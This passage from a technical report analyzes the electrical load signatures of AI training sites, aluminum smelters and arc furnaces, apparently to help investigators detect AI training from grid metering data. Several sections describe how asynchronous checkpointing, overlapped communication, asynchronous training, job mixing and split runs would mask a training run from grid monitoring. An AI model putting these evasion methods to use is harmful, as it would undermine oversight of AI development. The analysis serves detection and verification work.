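Papers on AI load often plot power curves that were not measured at a data center. Cheerla found that almost all simulation studies of grid oscillations caused by AI load use synthetic load profiles or profiles derived from computing records. The 2025 study of wide-area oscillations also models its training load, with power varying randomly around a dominant frequency, because measurements from the newest data centers were not public.

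Krajacic and colleagues show three load profiles from AI training, which they label as real-world traces. In the first, the load stays high and dips whenever the GPUs synchronize. In the second, bursts of computing alternate with short idle periods. In the third, the load steps between two levels like a square wave. They filter out the fast variations and turn the third profile into a model load that alternates between 50 and 100 percent of its rating once a second. Their stability results come from connecting this idealized load to simulated grids. They also describe a faster fluctuation of 5 to 30 Hz during the high-power part of some training cycles, which their model leaves out.

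Vercellino and colleagues measured the power of individual jobs ten times a second and used the recordings to model a whole facility. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts on 16 servers, particularly during pauses to generate test images for evaluating the model. The modeled facility is a 10 MW data center where many customers run separate jobs, between about 2,500 and 10,000 a day depending on how busy it is. At an average utilization of 80 percent, its load averaged 5.9 MW, was at 7 MW or above half the time, and peaked at 7.3 MW.

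That flat top doesn't help much in judging a single large run. The model calculates power once a minute, which is far too slow to capture iterations, and it includes thousands of small jobs that start at different times. It also leaves out cooling. The model does show how a busy site with a mix of jobs can look steady even though every job inside it fluctuates.

| Trace | What it covers | Status |
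|---|---|---|
| Choukse and colleagues | A production training job on H100 racks, a few minutes, relative power | Measured inside the data center |
| Dominion's record, reported by Cheerla | About a year of data-center load at roughly 0.40 Hz | Measured on the grid |
| Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuning on four GPUs at a time | Measured at the GPU |
| Vercellino and colleagues, single jobs | Up to 64 GPUs, ten readings a second | Measured at GPUs and processors |
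| Vercellino and colleagues, whole facility | 10 MW of mixed jobs, one value a minute | Modeled from measured jobs |
| Krajacic and colleagues | Three training profiles; a 1 Hz square wave | Profiles labeled real-world; square wave modeled |

### Checkpoints, starts, failures and job ends

Some changes in load last much longer than an iteration, and the most regular of these come from checkpoints. Uptime Institute (2026), a data-center research and certification company, reports that power drops steeply when a large cluster saves a checkpoint. Choukse and colleagues say only that the computing parts of the GPU are idle or underused during the save, and do not say how long the dip lasts.

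Wang and colleagues recorded how far power falls when a training job saves a checkpoint. Computing largely stopped during a save, and power dropped to a steady level near the "active-GPU baseline", roughly what a GPU draws when it has a program loaded but little to compute. This drop resembles the trough of an ordinary iteration but lasts longer. The recordings came from four-GPU jobs that saved far more often than a large run would, but the same mechanism should apply to large runs.

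At the 100 MW site, a checkpoint would therefore lower the load to about 60 MW, or perhaps 40 MW if the other server equipment and the network also went idle. The example in the previous section had the load falling to 15 MW, which is too low for a site with its cooling still running. If the average load is 80 MW, a 30-second dip to between 40 and 60 MW would lower one 15-minute meter reading by 0.7 to 1.3 MW instead of 2 MW, so checkpoints would be even harder to find in billing data.

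The length of a dip depends on how much data the run saves and how quickly storage can write it. A model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, takes about 4.9 terabytes to save if the run stores each parameter and its two running averages at four bytes per number. Storage that writes one terabyte a second would take about 5 seconds, and storage a tenth as fast would take about 49. Dips of a few seconds to nearly a minute are plausible, so an investigator shouldn't treat any particular length as typical.

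Asynchronous checkpointing removes most of the wait. The GPUs copy their state to the memory of the server's ordinary processors and resume computing while those processors write the copy to storage. If the 4.9 terabytes were spread over 1,000 GPUs, each would have 4.9 gigabytes to copy, which takes about a tenth of a second at 50 gigabytes a second. A pause that short would not stand out from the troughs of ordinary iterations. A run that saves this way may therefore have no visible checkpoint dips, so their absence is weak evidence that a site is not training a model.

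When a job started in the fine-tuning tests by Vercellino and colleagues, the initial ramp-up phase lasted about three minutes while the software loaded the model and data and set up the GPUs. Wang and colleagues saw two plateaus in power during this phase. The GPUs then began their first iterations together, so a large job would add tens of megawatts in a short time unless the operator staggered the start.

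If one GPU or network link fails, the others cannot complete their data exchange, and the whole job stalls. The load would stay near its trough until the software removed the faulty machine and reloaded the last checkpoint, and then the start-up pattern would repeat. Unlike checkpoints, failures come at irregular times, and the outage can last from under a minute to much longer.

The end of a job can cause the largest step in load. Vercellino and colleagues measured 420 watts for an idle server with four H100s, about an eighth of its 3,520-watt maximum. In Meta's plan, the racks of GPU servers account for roughly 70 percent of the site's total power, which includes cooling. If they all went idle at once, the load of a 100 MW site would fall by about 61 MW. It would then stay low until another job started, which might take minutes in a busy cluster.

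### Overlapped communication, several jobs and split runs

The most direct way to weaken the pattern is to keep the GPUs computing while they exchange data. The backward pass produces the gradients for the model's last layers first, so a GPU can send these while it works on the earlier layers. The power then falls only during the part of the exchange that doesn't overlap with computation, which engineers call exposed communication. In the third row of the spectrum table, where exposed communication is 5 percent, the amplitude at 0.5 Hz is 4 MW instead of 25 MW.

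The dips would be just as deep if the GPUs still dropped to low power. They would last a tenth of a second, long enough for about three reports from an ordinary synchrophasor unit. So overlap makes a run harder to find at its basic frequency but easier to detect with a fast instrument.

Operators have not managed to overlap all communication with computing. Choukse and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most jobs of this kind kept a significant synchronization step at the end of each iteration. Meta planned its 150 MW site on the assumption that software would overlap communication and computing well. Ardestani and colleagues nevertheless attribute substantial data-center-scale power swings to exposed communication, which does not overlap with computing, and they developed a way to smooth the swings. Bashir and colleagues list stragglers (machines slower than the rest) and pipeline bubbles (gaps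 in which one group of GPUs waits for another's output) as other causes.

Asynchronous training would go further by letting each GPU continue without waiting for the latest corrections from all the others. The GPUs' power use would then no longer rise and fall together, but Choukse and colleagues note that this method can make the model less accurate or slow its training. An operator with a strong reason to hide the training might accept those drawbacks.

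Running several jobs at once weakens the pattern without any new training method. Ardestani and colleagues describe site-wide swings as a problem that arises when one job occupies a large majority of the GPUs. If ten equal, unrelated jobs shared the 100 MW site and each swung by 4 MW, the combined standard deviation would be about 6 MW, compared with 20 MW for a single job of the same total size. Each job would still have its own frequency, so a long record sampled at a high rate might show ten faint rhythms instead of one strong one.

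*Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) analyzes a real cluster of this kind, with 448 older GPUs and many users. Changes in the number of GPUs assigned to jobs explained only 31 percent of the variance in power from one five-minute interval to the next. The rest came from changes inside running jobs. The load of a mixed-use cluster can therefore depend on more than when jobs start and stop, even over a few minutes. The cluster is too small, and the five-minute intervals are too long, to show much about iteration swings at a large site.

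Splitting one run over several sites would hide it effectively only if each site's part were small compared with its other load. Each site's GPUs still have to exchange data with each other, so the site's power draw swings in proportion to the number of GPUs it contributes. If the sites also synchronize with one another on every iteration, their power draw swings at the same frequency, and time-stamped records from different substations could reveal the match. Slow links between the sites might lengthen the exchange and deepen the swings. If the sites synchronize only once in many iterations, each would look like a separate training job.

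### Inference and reinforcement learning

Inference also has a power cycle, but far fewer GPUs share it. Wang and colleagues describe two phases in answering a request. The GPU first processes the whole prompt in parallel, drawing high power for a short time. It then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing less power because it spends much of that time fetching data from memory. In their recordings, GPU power fell to its idle level during a checkpoint but not during continuous serving.

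An inference server that always handles the same number of requests at once can draw power in a regular cycle, because the requests start together, finish at similar times and are replaced by the next group. Each cycle lasts roughly as long as it takes to answer one request, so a record from a single server might look a little like training. But thousands of servers answering different users are not coordinated with one another, so their cycles should mostly cancel. Krajacic and colleagues also expect smaller load fluctuations from inference because fewer servers work in synchrony. Uptime Institute states that inference does not create patterns like those of training.

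Patel and colleagues, cited by Vercellino and colleagues, used measurements from Microsoft's cloud to compare how far the power draw of training and inference clusters stayed below the available limit. Training clusters left a margin of only about 3 percent because their peaks coincided, while inference clusters left about 21 percent, even though individual servers had high peaks.

Vercellino and colleagues used request data from Microsoft to model the daily cycle of inference load at a 1 MW site. The modeled load rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was higher on weekdays. The daily cycle faded at an average utilization of 80 percent, because the servers were often already full. Inference would therefore be easier to recognize at a site with plenty of spare capacity than at a crowded one, whose quarter-hour readings could be as flat as those of a training run.

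Reinforcement learning lies between the two. A model produces many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model. Producing the attempts is inference, and adjusting the model is ordinary synchronized training. If the same GPUs do both in turn, the site might alternate between minutes of weakly coordinated load and shorter periods of strong swings. If one group of GPUs produces attempts continuously while another trains, only the second group would cause swings. With 20 percent of the GPUs training, the 40 MW swing at the example site would shrink to about 8 MW. These patterns are inferred from how the training works, and a measured trace could look quite different, especially if the attempts vary greatly in length and leave some GPUs waiting for others.

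## The steady load of an aluminum potline

All the cells in a potline carry the same current, so their power draw rises and falls together, like that of the GPUs in a training run. In ordinary operation, though, the current hardly changes.

### The cell and the size of the line

In a modern cell, 16 to 56 carbon anodes hang in a bath of molten cryolite, a fluoride salt. *Optimisation of Power Modulation for Hall-Héroult Cells* (Wong, Larkin et al., 2025) gives the bath's usual temperature as 955 to 970 °C. Current flows from the anodes through the bath into the pool of liquid aluminum below. Oxygen released from the aluminum oxide burns the carbon away, so workers keep replacing the anodes.

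A cell needs only about 4 volts. Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Mass Coupled Modeling and Optimal Scheduling of Aluminum Smelting Loads*, write the voltage as

U = E + R × I

E is the voltage the chemical reaction needs at any current, about 2.16 V. R is the resistance of the bath, electrodes and connections, and I is the current. In one example, a line of 280 cells runs at 500 kiloamperes (kA) and draws about 553 MW.

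A line of 300 cells at 4.2 V and 400 kA draws

300 × 4.2 V × 400,000 A = 504 MW

This is five times the load of the 100 MW site in the earlier examples. An older line with 160 cells at 150 kA would draw 101 MW, nearly the same as that site.

The cells are connected in series, so their voltages add up, and the 300-cell line needs 1,260 V. Rectifiers supply this voltage by converting the grid's alternating current into direct current. The transformers that GE (2018) offers for aluminum rectifiers deliver at most 115 kA each, so a 400 kA line needs at least four in parallel. Smelters typically have four to six, with some spare capacity for repairs.

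### Why operators hold the current constant

A cell produces metal in proportion to its current, so any hour at reduced current means lost production. At 400 kA, if 93 percent of the current makes metal, each cell yields about 3 tonnes a day and the line about 900.

Heat is the stricter constraint. The molten cryolite bath is corrosive, and only a crust of frozen bath, called the ledge, protects the cell's side walls. If the cell gets too hot, the ledge melts and the bath corrodes the walls. If it gets too cold, the ledge grows inward and the bath begins to freeze. Shen and colleagues put the safe range at roughly 950 to 970 °C, with the bath 5 to 15 °C above its freezing point. In their simulation, a 5 percent cut in power brought the bath to the lower limit after about six hours. They have not yet checked the model against measurements from a working cell.

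Short interruptions do little harm because the cells store so much heat. A potline can lose power for several minutes to three hours at most, depending on the state of the cells and the weather, according to *Providing Reliability Services through Demand Response* (Todd, Caufield and colleagues, 2009), a study by the aluminum company Alcoa and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Shen and colleagues cite costs of tens of millions of dollars for restarting a whole line after its cells freeze.

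### What does vary

Todd and colleagues report that a smelter's load factor is typically at least 95 percent, and at least 98 percent at Alcoa's Warrick smelter in Indiana. They put the normal variation at about 1 percent of the load. Elsewhere they give it as 2 to 4 MW (20 to 25 percent of a 10 to 15 MW signal), which is less than 1 percent of a load of about 500 MW.

Most of what happens inside individual cells is too small to notice. Suppose each cell's voltage wanders by 0.05 V (one standard deviation) as feeders add oxide and motors adjust the anodes. That is 20 kilowatts per cell at 400 kA. The cells share a current, but these disturbances are independent, so across 300 cells they add up to only

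20 kW × √300 ≈ 350 kW

or less than 0.1 percent of the load. Anode changes disappear in the same way. If every cell had 36 anodes that each lasted four weeks, workers would replace nearly 400 a day. A new block is cold and carries little current for some hours, but even if it raised the cell's voltage by 0.1 V, the load would rise by just 40 kilowatts.

Anode effects are much larger. When a cell runs short of dissolved oxide, a film of gas forms under the anodes and blocks the current, which makes the cell's voltage jump to tens of volts. An extra 30 V at 400 kA adds 12 MW, or 2.4 percent of the line's load, until the control system feeds in more oxide and breaks up the film.

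That figure assumes the rectifiers hold the current at 400 kA. If they held their voltage at 1,260 V instead, the load would fall. The chemical reaction takes 648 V, leaving 612 V to drive the current through the resistance. Losing 30 V of that would cut the current by about 5 percent and the load by about 25 MW. Rectifier controls take time to correct the current, so a fast instrument might record a brief dip followed by a bump.

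Anode effects release carbon tetrafluoride, a potent greenhouse gas, so smelters count them, and the reported emissions allow a rough estimate of how often they occur. Plants in the International Aluminium Institute's *2019 anode effect survey result* (2020) emitted 637 tonnes of the gas while making 20.9 million tonnes of metal, or 0.03 kilograms per tonne. For the most common type of cell, the usual conversion is 0.12 to 0.14 kilograms per tonne for each minute of anode effect per cell per day. The average cell therefore spends about a quarter of a minute a day in anode effect, which adds up to a little over an hour a day across a 300-cell line. If each event lasted two minutes, there would be about 35 a day. One such event would raise a 15-minute meter reading by 1.6 MW, or 0.3 percent.

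Several cells can have an anode effect at once. *Method and apparatus for detection of anode effect*, an old patent that describes cells of only 50 to 60 kA, states that this can cause serious surges in the load on a plant's rectifiers.

Operators also change the current deliberately. At Warrick, a tap changer, a mechanical switch on the transformer, raises or lowers the voltage in steps that each change the power by 0.7 to 1.2 MW. Because the resistive part of the cell voltage rises with the current, a 1 percent change in current changes the 504 MW line's power by about 1.5 percent.

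The most abrupt changes are planned interruptions. For some maintenance jobs, operators open a circuit breaker, and the line's entire load disappears within a few AC cycles. The load returns after they close the breaker a few minutes later. If a potline's load stays near zero for a day, the line has probably shut down, and restarting it usually takes weeks or months.

### Harmonics and power factor

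A rectifier draws current in steps, which distorts the smooth wave of the grid. The number of steps per cycle, called the pulse number p, determines which harmonics appear. They fall one below and one above each multiple of p, and in an ideal rectifier the harmonic at h times the grid frequency is 1/h the size of the main current. A 6-pulse rectifier produces a 5th harmonic of 20 percent and a 7th of 14 percent. A 12-pulse rectifier cancels those two, so its first harmonics are the 11th and 13th, at 9 and 8 percent.

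Smelters cancel more harmonics by slightly shifting the timing of each rectifier unit. *A pot line Rectiformer scheme with hybrid-shunt active power filter* (Albasri, Al-Mawsawi and Al-Mahari, 2022) describes a conventional arrangement of six 12-pulse units with shifts of 5 degrees, which together act as a 72-pulse rectifier. In a perfect station of this type, the first harmonics would be the 71st and 73rd. Power-quality monitors usually report only up to the 50th, so their records would show almost no harmonics from it.

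In real stations the rectifier units never match exactly, so some 5th and 11th harmonic current remains, and smelters install filters tuned to those frequencies. Albasri and colleagues, who used data from the smelter company Aluminium Bahrain, write that all the units are in service for about 80 percent of the year. The rest of the time, at least one is out of service and the harmonics cancel less completely. In one of their simulations, with a rectifier unit and a block of filters both out of service, the distortion exceeded the recommended limit by 8 percent. A utility's monitor might therefore show harmonics that stay nearly constant for weeks and then shift to a new level during a repair.

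The filters also correct the power factor, which is the power a current delivers as a share of the most it could deliver at the same voltage. Rectifiers lower it by drawing reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing work. Wiestner, Winter and Schraner (2009), in *Preserving Power Quality for Cost Effective Smelter Power Consumption*, put the correction needed at 200 to 300 megavolt-amperes or more for each large potline. Without correction, a 504 MW line drawing 250 megavolt-amperes of reactive power would have a power factor of 0.90. All three worked for ABB, which sells the equipment, but 26 of the 30 recent potlines they counted had correction, which suggests that it is normal.

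Switching a filter in or out causes a visible step in the grid voltage. One of the filter banks Wiestner and colleagues describe supplies 55 megavolt-amperes. Switching it would move the voltage by about 1.1 percent on the connection in the earlier flicker example.

### Smelters that sell grid services

Some smelters vary their load on purpose because grid operators pay them to help balance supply and demand. They can lower the current while raising the anodes, so that the added resistance keeps the heat constant, or they can change the current alone and let the cells' stored heat absorb the difference. Wong and colleagues trace such trials back to the 1970s oil crisis and note that poor heat control sometimes froze the bath at the bottom of the cells.

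Warrick is the best documented American case of a smelter adjusting its load for the grid. In 2008 Alcoa connected the smelter's rectifier controls to the regional grid operator, which sent a new instruction every four seconds. In the first tests the smelter moved its load up and down by 10 MW, then by 15 MW, about 3 percent of its total. The load changed less often than every four seconds, because the operator often held it down for 30 to 40 minutes at a time. Even so, the tap changers moved up to 500 percent more often than before.

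By 2011 the smelter was offering much more. *Dynamic Demand Response*, an Alcoa presentation (Todd, 2011), lists 70 MW of the smelter's 470 MW load as under the operator's direct control around the clock. From January to mid-October the plant failed to respond in only 4 of 6,818 hours. Another 75 MW served as an emergency reserve, which the operator switched off 52 times in 2010 and 36 times in roughly the first nine months of 2011, for about 40 minutes on average.

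Metering data from Warrick's grid connection would also have been misleading, because the site had its own coal-fired power station that could cover the smelter's whole demand. Alcoa explained that the grid operator then saw no load from the smelter, which had a peak load of 540 MW. According to Todd and colleagues, the transmission lines could not have supplied the full plant, so a smelter's size does not always indicate how much power its grid connection can deliver.

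The German aluminum producer TRIMET has gone further. Its Essen smelter has 360 cells in three halls, and it has run 120 of them flexibly since May 2019, according to NRW.Energy4Climate's *Flexible electrolysis process for aluminium by TRIMET*. Heat exchangers on these cells control how much heat escapes, so the temperature can stay stable while the power changes. AlCircle's *Trimet Aluminium starts trial operation of its ‘virtual battery’* reports that the hall can run 25 percent above or below its normal power for up to 48 hours, or at zero for up to an hour, and that this provides about 2,000 megawatt-hours of storage. If that figure counts the full range from 25 percent below to 25 percent above for 48 hours, the hall normally draws about 83 MW, close to the size of the 100 MW site.

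TRIMET describes its ordinary operations more cautiously in *Stellungnahme zum Thema Industrienetzentgelte* (2026), a submission to the German network regulator. The company says that its aluminum production cannot continuously follow market prices and that smelting cells can usually reduce their load more easily than increase it. It proposes that large industrial sites qualify for lower grid fees by offering 2 to 5 percent of their contracted capacity as flexibility. TRIMET has a financial reason to keep that requirement low, just as it had a reason to advertise the 25 percent in 2019. But the studies Shen and colleagues review show a similar gap. Estimates based on plant data and field tests range from 1.5 to 4 percent, while changes of 10 to 30 percent are physically possible but hard to achieve reliably.

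TRIMET also sells primary reserve, a service in which the load changes automatically in response to the grid's frequency. These changes are short, and the company says it can neither predict nor schedule them. In a utility's records they would look random unless an engineer compared them with the grid's frequency over the same period.

### The profile a utility would expect

The table scales these figures to a 100 MW potline with 160 cells at 150 kA. Each anode effect adds 4.5 MW, a larger share of the load than on the 504 MW line because each cell is a larger part of the line.

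| Time scale | Ordinary potline | Potline that sells grid services |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Within about 1 MW of the average, apart from some 20 anode effects a day and rare maintenance interruptions | Also moves by about 3 MW on the operator's signal, or by up to 15 MW in a program like Warrick's in 2011 |
| Hours | Flat; a full interruption lasts three hours at most | Reductions of about 16 MW for 40 minutes, some 50 times a year |
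| Days | No difference between day and night or weekday and weekend | With heat exchangers, up to 25 MW above or below normal for two days |
| Months | Load factor of 95 to 98 percent | Slightly lower load factor |

The average load can drift over months and years. The Bell Bay smelter in Australia gradually raised its current between 1988 and 2008 to make more metal (Bearne, 2009), which a utility would record as slow growth in load. Cells also wear out after several years. Workers bypass a worn cell while they rebuild it, which lowers the 100 MW line's load by about 0.6 MW.

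## The fluctuating load of an electric arc furnace

An electric arc furnace goes from nearly no load to full power and back with every heat, some twenty times a day, whereas an aluminum potline's load changes by a few megawatts on an ordinary day. The furnace's slow cycle comes from feeding and emptying it, and the faster variation within each heat comes from the arc.

### One heat

A crane drops a bucket of scrap into the furnace, often onto liquid steel left over from the previous heat. The roof closes, and the electrodes come down until an arc strikes. CMP, a materials research center funded by the Electric Power Research Institute, described the next stages in a late-1990s guide for utilities. The arc bores down through the scrap and forms a pool of liquid beneath it. While the scrap shields the furnace walls, the operator can raise the voltage, lengthen the arc and melt at full power.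 Near the end the walls are exposed, so the operator shortens the arc again. Oxygen burns off carbon, the steel reaches its final temperature, and workers tap it into a ladle.

Loose scrap takes up much more room than the steel it melts into, so many furnaces stop halfway for a second bucket. *CFD Modeling of HBI/scrap Melting in Industrial EAF* gives the timing of one heat at the American steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs. The first bucket held 65.7 tonnes, which melted for 32 minutes. The operators then withdrew the electrodes, added 66.2 tonnes and ran the furnace for about 47 minutes more, melting and refining at the same time for the last 21. Most new steel shops aim to go faster, and CMP gives their target as 50 to 60 minutes from one tapping to the next, with 360 to 400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per ton of steel. Burning carbon, iron and natural gas supplies the rest of the energy.

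An arc furnace's power starts and stops abruptly. *Demand Response Method Considering Multiple Types of Flexible Loads in Industrial Parks* (2022) describes the load curve of a refining furnace, which is a smaller type of arc furnace than the melting furnace. The refining furnace's power climbs within a few seconds of the arc striking, fluctuates within a band around a set level, and stops when the operator lifts the electrodes and breaks the arc.

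### The heat in 15-minute readings

Suppose the 100 MW site houses one large furnace with a 55-minute heat. It melts for 20 minutes, stops for 5 to take a second bucket, melts for another 20 and spends 10 on tapping and preparation. The load is 100 MW during melting and 8 MW otherwise. *Electric Arc Furnaces Scheduling under Electricity Price Volatility with Reinforcement Learning* (Pi, Fan and Xu, 2025) is the source for the lower figure, since its model furnace draws 8 percent of full power between melts. Each heat uses about 69 megawatt-hours, enough for 170 to 190 tons of steel at CMP's rates.

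A billing meter would record these averages, in megawatts, over three heats:

100, 69, 100, 39, 100, 69, 69, 69, 69, 100, 39

The furnace spends more than a quarter of its time at 8 MW, but no reading falls below 39 MW because each period at that load is shorter than the metering interval. The load factor is about 0.75. If every heat took exactly 55 minutes, the sequence of readings would repeat every 2 hours and 45 minutes. Real heats vary by several minutes, so the high and low readings would come in a less regular order.

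A steel shop can have several furnaces, which complicates the metering record further. Pi and colleagues simulated three furnaces on a connection that could not carry all of them at full power. Their scheduling programs staggered the melts and moved production into hours with cheap electricity. Staggering fills the gaps between heats in the combined load, and following prices adds a daily pattern unrelated to the melting process. The simulation used real New York electricity prices but no records from a working plant.

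Hourly meter readings can reveal a good deal about a factory. *Production Scheduling Identification* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 21 days of hourly meter data and electricity prices to estimate the equipment ratings and storage limits of a steel-powder plant and a cement plant. The resulting load models came within 8.5 and 5.2 percent of models built from the plants' private data. Neither plant runs an arc furnace. The method also assumes that the analyst already knows the industry and that the plant schedules its work to keep its electricity bill low, and these assumptions would fail at a site that was hiding its activity.

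### How the arc behaves

Alternating current passes through zero 120 times a second on a 60 Hz grid. The arc has to relight each time, and among cold scrap it sometimes fails to. Its length also changes within milliseconds as the metal melts and shifts, according to Chekuri, Ramarao and Prashanth (2026), in *STATCOM-Based Flicker Mitigation in Electric Arc Furnace Systems*. Motors raise and lower each electrode to correct the arc length, but too slowly to follow these changes. The power therefore fluctuates over a broad band of frequencies, and people perceive the part between about 1 and 25 Hz as flicker.

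An alternating-current furnace has three electrodes, one for each phase (wire) of the supply. At any moment one arc may be long, another short and the third out. When one arc goes out, the current runs down one of the remaining electrodes and back up the other, so the utility's three phases carry unequal currents. This imbalance changes from moment to moment.

An arc also distorts the current, because its voltage does not rise in proportion to the current through it. The resulting harmonics change from cycle to cycle, unlike the steady ones from a smelter's rectifiers. Fluctuation in the current adds distortion at frequencies between the harmonics. For example, a 10 Hz variation creates components at 50 and 70 Hz. A standard power-quality monitor can separate these from the 60 Hz wave, but the components of a 0.5 Hz training swing are too close to 60 Hz for it to do so.

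The fluctuation is strongest early in the heat. *Static VAR Compensator Fails to Mitigate Flicker from Electric Arc Furnace Operation* (Sharma, 2011) reports measurements at an American steel plant on a 138-kilovolt line, where the utility's customers had complained. The short-term flicker index, Pst, reached 2.7 while the scrap was first melting and fell once the arc burned over a flat pool of liquid. A utility that keeps only ten-minute Pst values could therefore still see separate heats as a series of peaks.

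### Why reactive power dominates flicker

As in the earlier flicker example, the voltage at the grid connection point changes by approximately

ΔV = (R × ΔP + X × ΔQ) / V

Reactive power has the larger effect because the network's reactance X is several times its resistance R.

The furnace's own circuit adds a second reason. The transformer, cables and electrodes have a nearly fixed reactance, in series with the resistance of the arc. Let a be the arc's resistance divided by that reactance, and let S be the power the furnace would draw if its electrodes touched the metal and short-circuited. Then

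P = S × a / (1 + a²)

Q = S / (1 + a²)

Active power P is greatest when a = 1, where P and Q both equal S/2. CMP gives the corresponding power factor, about 0.707, as the theoretical point of maximum power. Near this maximum, small changes in the arc leave P almost constant, while Q still rises or falls.

Figures from a steel mill in Austria illustrate the difference. *Electric Arc Furnace with Static Var Compensator*, by Hackl, Renner and colleagues, gives S as 81.6 megavolt-amperes (MVA) for the Breitenfeld furnace and the short-circuit capacity of the 110-kilovolt grid as 955 MVA. If X is seven times R, as in the grid that Chekuri and colleagues simulated, X is about 12.5 ohms and R about 1.8 ohms. The table starts from an arc at maximum power, treats the three phases as equal, and gives reactive power in megavars (Mvar).

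| Event | Change in active power | Change in reactive power | Change in voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc resistance falls by a fifth | −1 MW | +9 Mvar | 0.9% lower |
| Electrodes short-circuit on the scrap | −41 MW | +41 Mvar | 3.6% lower |
| All arcs go out | −41 MW | −41 Mvar | 4.8% higher |

In the first row, the reactive term lowers the voltage by about 1,020 volts and the active term raises it by 16 volts. A voltage swing of about 0.3 percent is noticeable at 8.8 Hz, so repeated small changes in the arc would be enough to cause visible flicker. Sharma's measurements also fit the second row, in which reactive power doubles, since the American furnace's demand mostly moved between 20 and 40 Mvar.

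The voltage relation also applies to loads that vary in a regular pattern. *Power Converters and Power Quality* (2016) uses it for particle accelerators, whose main power supplies cause flicker by repeating the same cycle of active and reactive power.

Engineers often predict a furnace's flicker with a simpler rule:

Pst ≈ K × S / (short-circuit capacity of the grid)

Breitenfeld's flicker stayed below a Pst of 4.75 for 95 percent of the time, and from that level Hackl and colleagues calculated K = 56. Published values of K for furnaces without compensation run from 48 to 85. On a grid with a capacity of 6,500 MVA, the same furnace would produce a Pst of only 0.7. CMP advises that a shop on such a grid, at 220 kilovolts or more, may need no special flicker equipment. A furnace twice as large on the 5,000 MVA connection from the earlier flicker example would reach a Pst of about 1.8. The cubes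 of the Pst values from independent sources roughly add, so two equal furnaces together produce only 1.26 times the Pst of one.

The flicker record depends as much on the grid as on the furnace. A utility with a strong grid may have had little trouble from a furnace, and so no reason to install a permanent power-quality monitor there.

### What compensators remove and what they leave

Mills on weaker grids install equipment that supplies the furnace's reactive power on site. A static var compensator (SVC) combines fixed capacitors, which supply reactive power, with a coil that absorbs a variable share of it. Electronic switches called thyristors control the coil's current but can change it only at certain points in each cycle. A STATCOM does the same job with a power converter that can adjust its output much faster.

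These compensators have ratings close to those of the furnaces they serve. Breitenfeld has a 70 Mvar SVC for a 57 MVA furnace. Hitachi Energy's *SVC for mitigation of flicker from electric arc furnaces* describes a 120 Mvar unit at Bayonne, France, for a 123 MVA furnace whose Pst would have reached about 4 without it. Hitachi Energy's *SVC Light® for grid code compliance of 220 kV steel plant connection* reports that a 140 MVA furnace in China could not have operated within the local flicker limits without compensation, so it received a 164 Mvar STATCOM.

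The results vary widely:

| Case | Pst without compensation | Pst with compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Hackl and colleagues, Austrian mill, SVC, measured | 4.75 | 2.4 to 2.9 |
| Sharma, American mill, SVC, measured | About 2.0 | About 2.0 |
| Chekuri and colleagues, small furnace, STATCOM, simulated | 2.22 | 0.85 |

The Austrian comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the SVC. Hackl and colleagues had predicted a flicker level of 4.26 with compensation, and they attribute the better result partly to the SVC's performance and partly to a stronger grid and a lower furnace voltage than they had assumed. Even 2.4 is well above the irritation threshold of 1, but that was the level at the mill's own connection. The utility had put the mill and other industrial customers on a separate circuit, which reduced the flicker that reached public networks. A data center that took over such a site might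 inherit that circuit.

The SVC in Sharma's study had enough capacity but reacted too slowly. It brought the average reactive power close to zero but left the fast variations in place and added some oscillations. The plant eventually replaced it.

STATCOMs do better. Hackl and colleagues cite an improvement factor above 5.3 from the literature but assumed a factor of 4 for planning. ABB, which makes the equipment, reports a factor above 4.5 at a Finnish steel plant.

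The simulated case needs more caution. Chekuri and colleagues modeled a 200-kilovolt-ampere furnace, hundreds of times smaller than the one at the example site. Their arc length follows a regular 8 Hz wave plus a smaller random variation. After finding that the supposedly random part repeated itself, they retested the controls on ten new sequences. The regular wave stayed in the model, however, so the results are better evidence about compensators than about how irregular a real arc is.

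Compensation does little to the active power. The STATCOM in that simulation holds about 50 kilojoules in its capacitor. Letting the capacitor's voltage sag by 5 percent would release about 5 kilojoules, enough to run the small furnace for a fortieth of a second. Smoothing power swings that last for seconds takes much more energy storage, which some data center compensators now include. An ordinary furnace compensator can therefore cut flicker sharply while leaving the on-off cycle of the heats and most of the fast variation in megawatts visible in a synchrophasor record.

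### Furnaces with steadier loads

A direct-current furnace has one large electrode instead of three smaller ones, as Nucor's *Circularity in Steel Series Part 2* explains. A rectifier feeds it, and a coil in the circuit slows changes in the current. CMP lists a 50 percent reduction in flicker among the design's claimed advantages, but the furnace may still need compensation. ABB describes an SVC that its engineers designed for a large direct-current furnace and a ladle furnace in Tuscaloosa, to keep Pst at 1 on the 230-kilovolt grid. As in a smelter, the rectifier draws on the three phases more evenly than three separate arcs do, and its main harmonics fall at fixed multiples of the grid frequency.

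Ladle furnaces adjust the temperature and chemistry of steel after tapping. Their arcs burn over liquid metal, so their load is steadier than that of a furnace full of scrap. They are also smaller; the one at Bayonne is rated at 25 MVA, about a fifth of the main furnace's rating. A ladle furnace can run while the main furnace is being emptied and refilled, which fills part of the gap in load between heats.

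Continuous charging changes the load most. In the Consteel process, a conveyor carries scrap into the furnace through the hot waste gas, and the scrap melts in a bath that is already liquid. The operator doesn't need to switch off the power to add a second bucket, and most of the violent early stage of the arc is gone. Other designs drop preheated scrap through a shaft. Primetals' *The EAF Quantum* (2024) claims that its shaft furnace always works over a flat bath, causes exceptionally little flicker, and can charge and tap with the power on.

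If such a furnace ran continuously, it could make the example site's steel at a steady 75 MW or less. Its 15-minute readings would then look much more like a potline's than like the readings above, which jump between 39 and 100 MW. An engineer would need a faster instrument to detect the arc.

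## Smoothing the swings with storage, power floors and dummy loads

Steel mills install compensators because utilities limit flicker, and an ordinary compensator corrects reactive power. At an AI training site the active power swings, and some utilities now limit those swings too. Data-center operators smooth the load with software, chip settings, capacitors and batteries. They also do this for their own benefit, since a site with large swings needs transformers and a grid connection big enough for the peaks.

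### What utilities limit

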